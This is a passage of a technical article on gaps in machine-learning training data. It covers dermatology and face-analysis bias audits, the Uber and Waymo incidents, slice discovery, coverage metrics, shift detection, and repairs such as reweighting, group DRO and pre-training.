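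Part of that difficulty arose because the model's scores reflected the wrong frequencies for the conditions. Adjusting the scores to suit the mix of conditions at Stanford, without training on any Stanford photos, raised accuracy by 4 points on clinicians' photos and 8 points on patients' photos. The model could therefore already recognise some of the conditions it had ranked too low. Adding Stanford cases of the less common conditions to the training data raised accuracy by about 13 points on both sets of photos.

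Rikhye and colleagues found no association between skin type and accuracy, but they had only 63 cases with skin types V or VI. On clinicians' photos of these patients, the uncertainty range for the model's accuracy was 49% to 74%, so accuracy could still differ substantially between skin types.

### Newer results on skin tone

Later evidence is mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, put the average gap at 0.07 in AUC and attributed it mainly to unbalanced training data. But an average gap isn't enough to establish the cause, and the other explanations also apply to the pooled studies.

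General-purpose models don't all show the same gap. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports a study in which ChatGPT-4o was 71% accurate on melanoma for skin types I and II but 42% accurate for types V and VI. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline in a later OpenAI model. They tested it on 460 lesions, 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. Using dermoscopic images alone, it correctly told cancers from harmless lesions in 63% of cases in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest.

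This doesn't show that OpenAI filled a gap in its data. The two studies used different images, and OpenAI has not published the training data for either model. GPT-5.2 was also right only 56% of the time overall, on a set where guessing would give about 50%, so it had little room to do worse on one group.

Even developers who have the training images often can't count the dark-skinned patients in them. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of images in the skin datasets under review had a label for skin type. Where labels exist, they can show very few dark-skinned patients. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) mentions a system whose validation data had less than 3% Fitzpatrick type V skin and a single case of type VI. The labels are also uncertain because, as *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*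 points out, the Fitzpatrick scale was not meant as a general measure of skin tone.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

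Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions:

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Both audits used the same photos, and Microsoft's error fell to 1.5% in the second. That couldn't have happened if the photos had lacked the necessary information or if many of their labels had been wrong, so most of the original errors must have come from the software.

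The record is less clear about what was wrong with it. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and IBM also described changes to both data and model. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each change contributed. The companies also had access to the test photos by then, so some of the improvement may be specific to similar photos.

The second audit added Amazon and Kairos, which had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women. This suggests that the problem was common in the industry. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data could explain it, but the companies did not publish the counts by skin tone and sex needed to confirm such a shortage.

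### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. One possible cause is a gap in training data. The combination of a person, a bicycle, darkness and no crosswalk was unusual, and the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found design faults that more training images wouldn't have fixed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber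 had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Better training data might have kept the classification stable, which would have preserved the record of her movement. But even if the software had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian, it was not designed to predict that she would cross there. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. Its findings don't include a count of similar scenes in the training data, so it is unknown whether such scenes were a blindspot, a weakspot or neither.

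### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Two of the 2025 recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, followed failures in particular kinds of scene. Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers before one recall and drove past stopped school buses before the other. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after cars drove into highway work zones in at least 13 incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

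The problem continued after the recall. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reports that by late November the company had recalled 4,488 cars over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and did not yet have a final fix.

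ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) comes closest to a public diagnosis, reporting that the software couldn't recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Waymo said only that it had "identified an area of improvement" there. The failure to recognise closures could come from a weakspot, since closures are much rarer than open lanes and their layouts vary. It could also come from sensors that detect cones too late at freeway speed. If the software did detect the cones, the fault could lie in the part that decides where the car may drive.

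The number of incidents doesn't help distinguish these explanations. Cars that run the same software will repeat the same mistake whatever its cause, and comparing them can't reveal underspecification the way comparing separately trained models can. The entries after the June recall show that the first remedy was not enough, but they would be equally likely whether Waymo had added too few examples or changed the wrong component.

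Waymo could narrow down the cause by replaying its recordings. If the software detected the cones and signs in time, more pictures of them are unlikely to help. If it missed them although they were clear in the sensor data, engineers could count the freeway closures in the training data, add more, and measure whether the software then misses fewer cones and signs. The public accounts don't include the result of such a replay or the number of closures in the training data.

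## Finding the gaps before and after deployment

Waymo's engineers know which recordings to study because their cars have already driven into closed lanes. Developers who want to find gaps before an accident usually start with a model's errors on held-out data. Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers test it on 1,000 held-out street images. About 10 will show night scenes, and a detector that is right on 60% of night scenes will get about four of those wrong, which gives the developers a clue to the weakspot. None of the 1,000 images will show snow, because they come from the same collection as the training images, so the test can't show how badly the detector does on snowy streets.

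*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges a major limitation of its search method, which can find a kind of error only if the validation data includes it.

Blindspots that arise by chance are a partial exception. In the earlier example of a thousand rare kinds of street scene, each making up one input in 10,000, about 368 had no example among 10,000 training images. A held-out set of 1,000 images would include about 35 of those 368 kinds, nearly always with one image each. The developers might see the errors, but they could seldom recognise a pattern from a single image.

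### Ten test images say little about a group

Suppose the detector gets 8 of the 10 held-out night scenes right. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured accuracy p on n images, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Night scenes tested | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
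| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

Ten night images are too few to tell whether the detector is almost as good at night as by day or little better than a coin toss. A detector that is right on 60% of night scenes has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right.

Searching many small groups can turn up some that look weak only by chance. If a model is 95% accurate on every group, it has a 1.2% chance of getting three or more images wrong in a group of 10. Among 1,000 such groups, about 12 will seem to be at most 70% accurate. Developers who find a weak group by searching therefore need to test the model again on new images from that group.

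### Slice discovery

Developers can calculate a model's accuracy on night scenes only if someone has recorded which images show them. Slice discovery methods search without such records for groups of inputs on which the model performs poorly. They turn each test input into a representation, find regions of the representation space with many errors, and produce a set of examples or a phrase that lets a person describe each region.

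| Method | Representation | How it forms groups | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The tested model's own | Moves and resizes one region until the average loss inside is as high as possible | A person looks at the examples |
| Domino | CLIP's, reduced to 128 numbers | Clusters inputs that have similar representations and similar errors | Software suggests a phrase |
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's own, reduced to two numbers | Clusters inputs by these two numbers and the model's confidence | A person looks at the examples |

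d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, give every input i a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ × (distance from xᵢ to μ)², 0)

Here xᵢ is the input's representation and τ sets how narrow the region is. With τ = 0.25, an input's weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 at distance 1, and 0 at distance 2 or more. The method adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. It also requires the weights to add up to at least a chosen size S, which stops the region from shrinking onto the single worst input. To find another region, it lowers the losses of the inputs it has already covered and repeats the search.

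For images, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset, because they couldn't see what the images in much smaller regions had in common. This minimum makes small weakspots harder to find. Night scenes are 1% of the pedestrian detector's held-out images, so they can supply at most half the required weight, and other images must supply the rest.

In a model that classified faces by gender, Spotlight found separate regions of side views, young children, shadowed faces, Asian faces, and Black faces in poor light, without using age or race labels. The images with the highest individual losses had no clear theme.

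PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A cluster with 40 errors in 50 images scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, and one with 60 errors in 600 images scores 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the smaller cluster comes first.

These methods can also find a blindspot if the test data comes from a different source than the training data. d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a language model trained to tell positive text from negative using only English sentences. When they tested it on Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Held-out sentences from the original collection could not have revealed this because they were also in English.

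### How often slice discovery finds planted groups

To measure how much these methods miss, researchers need models whose weak groups they already know. Plumb and colleagues built such models with SpotCheck, their collection of synthetic images of squares and other shapes. They planted the weak groups by mislabeling training images, which they chose as the most reliable way to do it. They then let each method report up to 10 groups per model.

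A reported group matched a planted group if at least 80% of its images belonged to the planted group. A planted group counted as found if the reported groups that matched it together covered at least 80% of its images. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on everyday photos from the COCO collection and lowered both thresholds to 50%. They also included Barlow, which fits a decision tree to another network's representation.

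| Method | Planted groups found, synthetic images | Reports that matched no planted group | Planted groups found, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The third column covers only synthetic images. A model trained on photos has weak groups besides the planted ones, so nobody can tell which reports are false.

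Even with the looser thresholds, the best method missed about half of the planted groups in photos. All four methods did worse when a model had several weak groups, often because they reported two groups as one. On the synthetic images, every method except Spotlight also did worse on groups that were rarer because more features defined them. Developers looking for weakspots should expect both difficulties, since a real model can have many weak groups, including rare ones.

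Wrong labels are a different problem from scarce examples, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted groups behave like natural ones. Wang and colleagues test scarcity more directly, because their evaluation includes models whose developers had removed most of the training examples of some kind. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much removing a given training example would change the loss on each test input. It then clusters test inputs that depend on the same training examples in similar ways, on the theory that the model gets them wrong for the same reason.

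For each scarce group, they checked how many of the 10 highest-ranked images or recordings in a reported group really belonged to it:

| Data | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos | 40% | 65% |
| Medical images | 39% | 57% |
| Medical time series | 60% | 64% |

So a person looking at InfEmbed's top 10 photos would see six or seven from the scarce group and three or four others. That may be enough to guess the theme, but the guess could easily be too broad or too narrow.

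### Whether people can use the results

Johnson and colleagues tested this last step with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, without knowing where each set came from.

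The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on the object.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. About half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, although PlaneSpot had done best at recovering planted groups.

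Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group had an obvious theme. Of the students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. The methods favour photos the model gets wrong, which can mislead people. If a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, it has no special trouble with them, but a method can pick out the other 10% and show a group of zebras with people that the model always gets wrong.

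The students also disagreed. Three students described each set, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, all three were different. Developers should therefore check a description on a few dozen new examples before acting on it.

### Searching along a list of named conditions

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the descriptions of weak groups in advance instead of guessing them. Safety experts list the dimensions that matter, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. CLIP labels each test image on every dimension, and a search algorithm calculates the error rate for each value and each pair of values. Every weak group therefore has a description, such as "young, partly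 hidden".

CLIP makes mistakes, and these can hide a weakness. Suppose the pedestrian detector is wrong on 40% of night images and 5% of day images. If only 70% of the images that CLIP labels "night" really show night, the error rate on them will be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with the formula

true error = [e₁ × q₀ − e₀ × (1 − q₁)] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

- e₁ is the error rate on images that CLIP labels as night, and q₁ is the fraction of those labels that are right.
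- e₀ and q₀ are the same for the images that CLIP labels as day.

If q₀ is 99%, then e₀ is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%, and the formula gives (29.5% × 0.99 − 5.35% × 0.3)/0.69 = 40%, the correct value. The formula assumes that the detector's error rate on night images doesn't depend on whether CLIP labels them correctly. This assumption often fails, since a blurred image can cause errors in both models. The researchers estimated q₁ and q₀ by checking 60 images by hand for each.

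They tested the method on a public image classifier that had to recognise a person in 202,599 celebrity portraits. It often failed when the person wore a hat. People had already labelled these portraits, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the true error rates:

| Group | True error rate | Using CLIP's labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in hats | 69% | 38% | 61% |
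| People in hats without a beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |

The correction came closer for women in hats but overshot for people without a beard. Even so, the seven groups it ranked as weakest included the six weakest by true rank. Domino's top group contained 64% of the classifier's errors, so it was too broad to point to any one cause. The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers defined the true weak groups using the same dimensions that it searches.

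They also applied it to a pedestrian detector trained on BDD100K. The detector's error rate averaged about 6% but reached 22% on one group that made up 14% of the pedestrians. For this model and another trained on Cityscapes street scenes, the weakest groups often involved hidden bodies, skin colour or clothing colour.

The search covers only the dimensions on the list and combines at most two at a time, so it could miss a weakness that appears only when darkness, rain and a bus occur together. Gannamaneni and colleagues also point out that the test data may not cover the conditions where people will use the model. Testers can't measure an error rate for a combination that has no test images, but they can use the list to notice that the combination is missing.

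### Checking the data against the intended operating conditions

Engineers who build self-driving cars write down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as road types, weather and times of day, and call this description the operational design domain. Guidance for cars, railways and aircraft, including a 2023 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses such descriptions to judge whether a dataset is complete. People write the description from their knowledge of the task, so it can include snow even if no image in the dataset shows it.

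de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, turn the comparison into a percentage. They list types of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and tags for the circumstances, such as a truck nearby. If N is the number of recorded scenarios of one type with one tag, then

coverage(n) = the sum of min(n, N) over all pairs of type and tag / (n × number of pairs)

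The minimum prevents a surplus of one combination from making up for a shortage of another. Suppose the pedestrian data should include people crossing the road and people waiting at the kerb, with images of each at night and in snow. There are 60 night images of people crossing, 40 of people waiting, and none in snow. With n = 1, coverage is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 50%, because half the combinations are blindspots. With n = 50, it is (50 + 40 + 0 + 0)/200 = 45%, which also reflects the shortage of people waiting at night. Unlike blind-spot mass, the measure doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs.

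de Gelder and colleagues applied it to drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, with 10 types of scenario and 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags described only the kinds of vehicles, their positions and their movements, so full coverage gives no information about snow or darkness. The score is only as good as the list.

They also looked for missing scenario types by checking how much of the recorded time fitted at least one of the 10 on the list. About a quarter fitted none, and adding a type for driving with no vehicle ahead closed that gap. This check can reveal a missing type only if the recordings contain examples of it.

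The conditions a model is designed for can also differ from those it is used in. If a company designs its car for dry roads and an owner drives it in a snowstorm, the data may cover all the intended conditions and still have a blindspot. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring this difference to future research.

### Coverage checks in 2025 and 2026

Most driving datasets don't have tags for every condition on an engineer's list. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, get some of the missing information from maps. They wanted data for automated trucks around the German city of Darmstadt, where tight roundabouts are difficult for long vehicles. They matched the GPS tracks of two public datasets with OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and counted the roundabouts:

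| Place or dataset | Roundabouts |
|---|---|
| nuScenes, recorded by car in Boston and Singapore | 4 |
| TruckScenes, recorded by truck in Bavaria | 10 |
| Within 10 km of central Darmstadt and open to trucks | 33 |

The map shows both what the recordings lack and where to drive to get more. However, the method counts places rather than images, and a model might learn enough from 10 varied roundabouts to handle the other 33. Maps also rarely help with temporary changes to the road. Kroth and colleagues note that datasets seldom label these and that no comparable database lists them, so this method would not have found a shortage of freeway closures in Waymo's data.

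In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling of events. They used 90,000 short scenes from Nuro's self-driving vehicles and a list of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They first fine-tuned a vision-language model to label 80,000 of the scenes, then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to predict those labels from representations that the vehicle's software had already computed.

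| Labeller | Time per scene | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 minutes | – |
| Image-and-text model | 69 seconds | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7 seconds | 0.80 |

F1 combines the share of flagged conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. The reference labels came mostly from expert-designed automated rules, so the scores partly measure agreement with those rules.

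A labeller with an F1 score of 0.80 is useful for estimating how common most conflicts are, but less reliable for proving that a rare one is present. Suppose a dataset of 90,000 scenes contains no example of some conflict, and the labeller wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000. The developers would see about 90 examples and conclude that the dataset covered it. A person should therefore check the examples whenever the count is low. SCOUT also depends on the vehicle's representations, so its labels will miss any feature of the scene that these leave out.

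### People who hunt for confident errors

A list of conditions can't include a problem that nobody thought of, so another approach is to ask many people to look for inputs that fool a model. In Google's CATS4ML challenge, Aroyo and Paritosh focused on "unknown unknowns", inputs on which a model is confident but wrong. Developers often ask people to label the inputs on which a model is least certain, which misses these errors.

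*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photos, and could use 23 labels, including "bird", "nurse" and "graduation". Only ten people submitted entries, but they produced 10,668 different pairs of image and label. The researchers then asked several dozen paid raters whether the labels were right and ran six image models on the same pairs.

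| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No clear agreement among people | 4,104 |
| Clear answer, and all six models right | 1,784 |
| Clear answer, and one to five models wrong | 4,070 |
| Clear answer, and all six models wrong | 710 |

People who know what an object is can find many errors that developers didn't expect. Most often, the models confused things that look alike, such as a bat and a bird. But people couldn't agree on the answer for 38% of the pairs, so the search also found many inputs for which no training data could settle the right answer.

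The results don't show how common such errors are, because participants chose what to submit. More than a quarter of the images were for "bird", which may only mean that misleading pictures of birds are easy to find. Everyone searched Open Images, so nobody could find a kind of photo it lacked. The researchers also didn't count similar images in the models' training data, so they can't tell which errors came from blindspots. A search for blindspots would work better if people could take new photos where the model will be used.

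### Flagging single unfamiliar inputs

Once a model is in use, its developers can compare live inputs with the training data. This doesn't require labels, so it can start on the first day. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags it if the score is too high. One common score rises as the model's confidence falls. Another is the distance from the input's representation to the nearest training examples. The commonality score from the handwriting experiment is related to these.

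Developers usually set the threshold on held-out data, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Suppose the pedestrian detector receives 10,000 images on a winter day and 100 of them show snow. If the alarm catches 80% of the snow images, it goes off for 80 of them and for about 495 of the other 9,900 images, so about 14% of the alarms are for snow. A car that slows down at each alarm would usually slow down unnecessarily, and a person reviewing the alarms would look through about seven images to find one with snow.

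The alarm misses an unfamiliar input if the model's prediction has high confidence, as the toy detector's did in deep snow, or if the network represents the input almost the same way as a familiar one.

A score that measures unfamiliarity can miss weakspots. The training data includes 100 night scenes, so a new night scene may lie close to one of them and pass as familiar, even though the detector is wrong on 40% of night scenes. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because the detector does badly even on night scenes that look familiar. The detector can therefore get rare but valid inputs wrong for months without setting off an alarm.

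An alarm can also be useless even when it correctly identifies an input as new. In the experiment with LEGO bricks, the network was slightly more accurate on camera angles missing from its training data than on those included. A perfect detector of new angles would have flagged every picture taken from the missing angles without finding a weakness.

### Testing whole batches

A change in live data may be undetectable in any single input but obvious across a thousand. A two-sample test compares a batch of live inputs with a batch of held-out ones and calculates whether chance could explain the difference. Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared many such tests in *Failing Loudly* (2019). They first reduced each image to a few numbers, because images contain too many pixels to compare directly. They got the best results by using the outputs of a classifier trained on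 the original data and testing each output separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the pedestrian detector gives 40% of held-out images and 47% of live images a probability below 0.3. The gap at that point is 7 percentage points. With batches of sizes n and m, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

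1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For 10,000 held-out images and 1,000 live ones, the threshold is 4.5 points, so a gap of 7 points would raise an alarm.

When the delivery company raises the share of night images from 1% to 20%, the gap can be as large as 19 points, depending on how differently the detector responds at night. The test can therefore give early warning that a weakspot has begun to matter. But if 1% of live images show snow and nothing else has changed, the expected gap can't exceed 1 point. With 10,000 held-out images, the threshold stays above 1.36 points however many live images the company collects, so a rare blindspot could cause accidents every week without making the test significant.

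With very large batches, the test has the opposite weakness and reacts to changes that don't affect accuracy. With a million images on each side, the threshold is 0.2 points. Rabanser and colleagues found that it helps to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, because people can look at the inputs it distinguishes most clearly and judge whether the change is harmful. The tests also assume independent inputs, so a thousand consecutive video frames from a car stopped at a red light can be mistaken for a shift.

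Nor will a shift test reveal errors in the long tail of rare kinds, since these belong to the training distribution too.

Labelling a random sample of live inputs avoids several of these problems. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so it can include both snow and night scenes, and the labels show whether the model was right. In a winter when 10% of images show snow, a sample of 1,000 will include about 100 snow images, enough to measure accuracy on them to within about 10 points. For rarer kinds of image, sampling soon becomes impractical. If people label 1,000 random images and find none of a particular kind, they can be 95% confident only that its share is below about 0.3%. A fleet that processes a million images a day could still encounter about 3,000 of them daily.

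## Which repairs work for missing examples and which for scarce ones

By the end of winter, the developers might confirm from labelled live images that the pedestrian detector is right on 60% of night scenes and 40% of snowy ones. Its training data still contains 100 images of night and none of snow. The developers can give the night images more weight in training, but to improve the detector in snow they need information from outside the dataset. If they can't get any, they can stop relying on the detector when it snows.

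### Reweighting

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

weight = probability in deployment / probability in training

Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* why reweighting works for scarce examples. An input with training probability p contributes p × loss to the expected training loss. Multiplying its loss by q/p, where q is its deployment probability, changes that contribution to q × loss, the same as in deployment. If p is 0 and q isn't, the weight is undefined. If p is above 0 but the training set happens to contain no inputs of that kind, the weight is defined but there is no example to apply it to. Reweighting therefore can't repair a blindspot.

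For a weakspot, suppose that 10 of 1,000 training examples are of a rare kind that will make up 20% of inputs in deployment. Each rare example gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each of the others gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. In the earlier model, whose single parameter θ settled at the rare kind's training share of 0.01, these weights move θ to 0.20 and reduce the average loss in deployment from 0.196 to 0.160.

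The price is more noise. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (10 × 20² + 990 × 0.81²) ≈ 215

A weighted average over the 1,000 examples is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 215. The model also still has only 10 examples of the rare kind to learn from.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Weighting training examples changes the result when a model can't reduce errors on one group without making more errors on another. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have this tradeoff.

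A classifier with one feature shows what happens instead. It has a common example at x = −1 and a rare one at x = 1, with a weight of 20 on the rare one. Its score is wx + b, and it predicts the rare class when the score is above 0. Once the losses are small, each is close to e^(−margin), where the margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of 0. For a given w, the best b satisfies

20 × e^(−(w + b)) = e^(−(w − b))

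so b is half of ln 20, or about 1.5, and the boundary between the classes lies at x = −1.5/w. Without weights it would lie at 0. But a larger w always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing it. The boundary is at −0.3 when w is 5 and at −0.03 when w is 50, so the effect of the weights fades as training goes on.

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also fades in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, weighting the classes by ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. The class weights strongly affected how often the networks predicted "dog" early in training, but the effect disappeared over the course of 1,000 passes through the data. Weight decay restored some of it, presumably because it keeps the network's parameters from growing so large. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory of the fading in *Understanding the role of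 importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of the experiment, and again a weighted loss made no difference to deep networks trained on unequal classes.

Weights can still be useful in practice. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually stop after three or four. They also found that discarding examples of one class changed the final predictions, and that weights could not undo the change. Developers with plenty of data can therefore discard examples from the common groups, but the model loses whatever it would have learned from them.

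### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the largest of the groups' average losses:

choose the model f that minimises max over groups g of (average loss of f on g)

Yang and colleagues note that minimising the largest group loss is the same as minimising the loss under the worst possible mix of the groups. The loss under any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Developers can therefore use this method without knowing how common each group will be in deployment, but they need training examples of every group, because a group without any has no training loss and can't count as the worst.

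Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. If a network fits every example, all the training losses are near 0, so the largest one provides little training signal. In the Waterbirds experiments, group DRO worked well with strong weight decay.

Another approach is to train the network normally, then retrain only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still represent the bird's shape, in which case the last layer only has to learn to use it.

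Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They tried 16 random settings for each method and ran the best one with three seeds. In their main comparison the methods had no group labels, so those that need groups had to treat each class as one. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Gaps in the training data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
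|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, rare attributes and classes | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert | Rare attributes and classes | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Rare attributes | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| NICO++ | Rare and unseen attributes, rare classes | 35.0% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen attributes | 76.8% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Living17 | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% |

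Existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy for two of the four types of shift, spurious correlations and class imbalance. They made little difference for attribute imbalance and did slightly worse than ordinary training for unseen attributes. Some individual rows are exceptions, and only three of the datasets have unseen attributes, so the benchmark alone is weak evidence about blindspots. But it is consistent with the argument that these methods need examples from a group to improve accuracy on it.

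Yang and colleagues then balanced the data for one part of the network at a time. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training:

| Type of shift | Balanced data for the representation | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

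The row for attribute imbalance suggests that the pedestrian detector would be hard to repair, because night is a rare attribute. If the representation doesn't capture what a pedestrian looks like in the dark, no last layer can make up for it. The developers would need to improve the representation, and even there the gain from balancing was small.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on which version of a model is chosen. On six datasets, choosing the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15.0 points below the best available. Choosing the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class reduced that gap to 1.8 points and requires no group labels. On some datasets, however, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the model's positive predictions were false alarms.

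### Pre-training

Pre-training has nearly the opposite strengths. The earlier theorem about logistic regression suggests it should help with unfamiliar inputs but not familiar ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on deep networks.

A pre-trained model may do better on shifted data because it is a better model overall. To allow for this, they measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary ImageNet images. The prediction comes from a line they fitted to the results of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. If the line predicts 50% and the model gets 58%, its effective robustness is 8 points.

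They used this measure on four artificial shifts, with a separate baseline trained from scratch for each:

| Difference between training and test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint goes with the label only in training | In-support | Close to zero |
| Some classes become more common and others rarer | In-support | Close to zero |
| Random tints appear only in the test images | Out-of-support | Substantial |
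| Test images are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Natural shifts gave a similar result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pre-trained models on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet. The highest effective robustness was 1.80%, although the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some models had substantial effective robustness. They gained more on the sketches that looked least like ImageNet photos than on sketches that could have been mistaken for ImageNet photos.

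Pre-training may help partly because it removes the blindspot. Two billion web images include many sketches, even if nobody has given them ImageNet's labels. Pre-training might help much less with a kind of input that is also missing from the pre-training data.

Yang and colleagues found that larger pre-training datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy. This need not contradict the results on in-support shifts, because they measured accuracy itself, and a model can improve on every group, including the worst, while doing no better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Pre-training may also help when there are only a few informative examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a study in which pre-training helped language models handle spurious correlations, because the models learned more from the few examples where those correlations did not hold.

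### Combining the two kinds of repair

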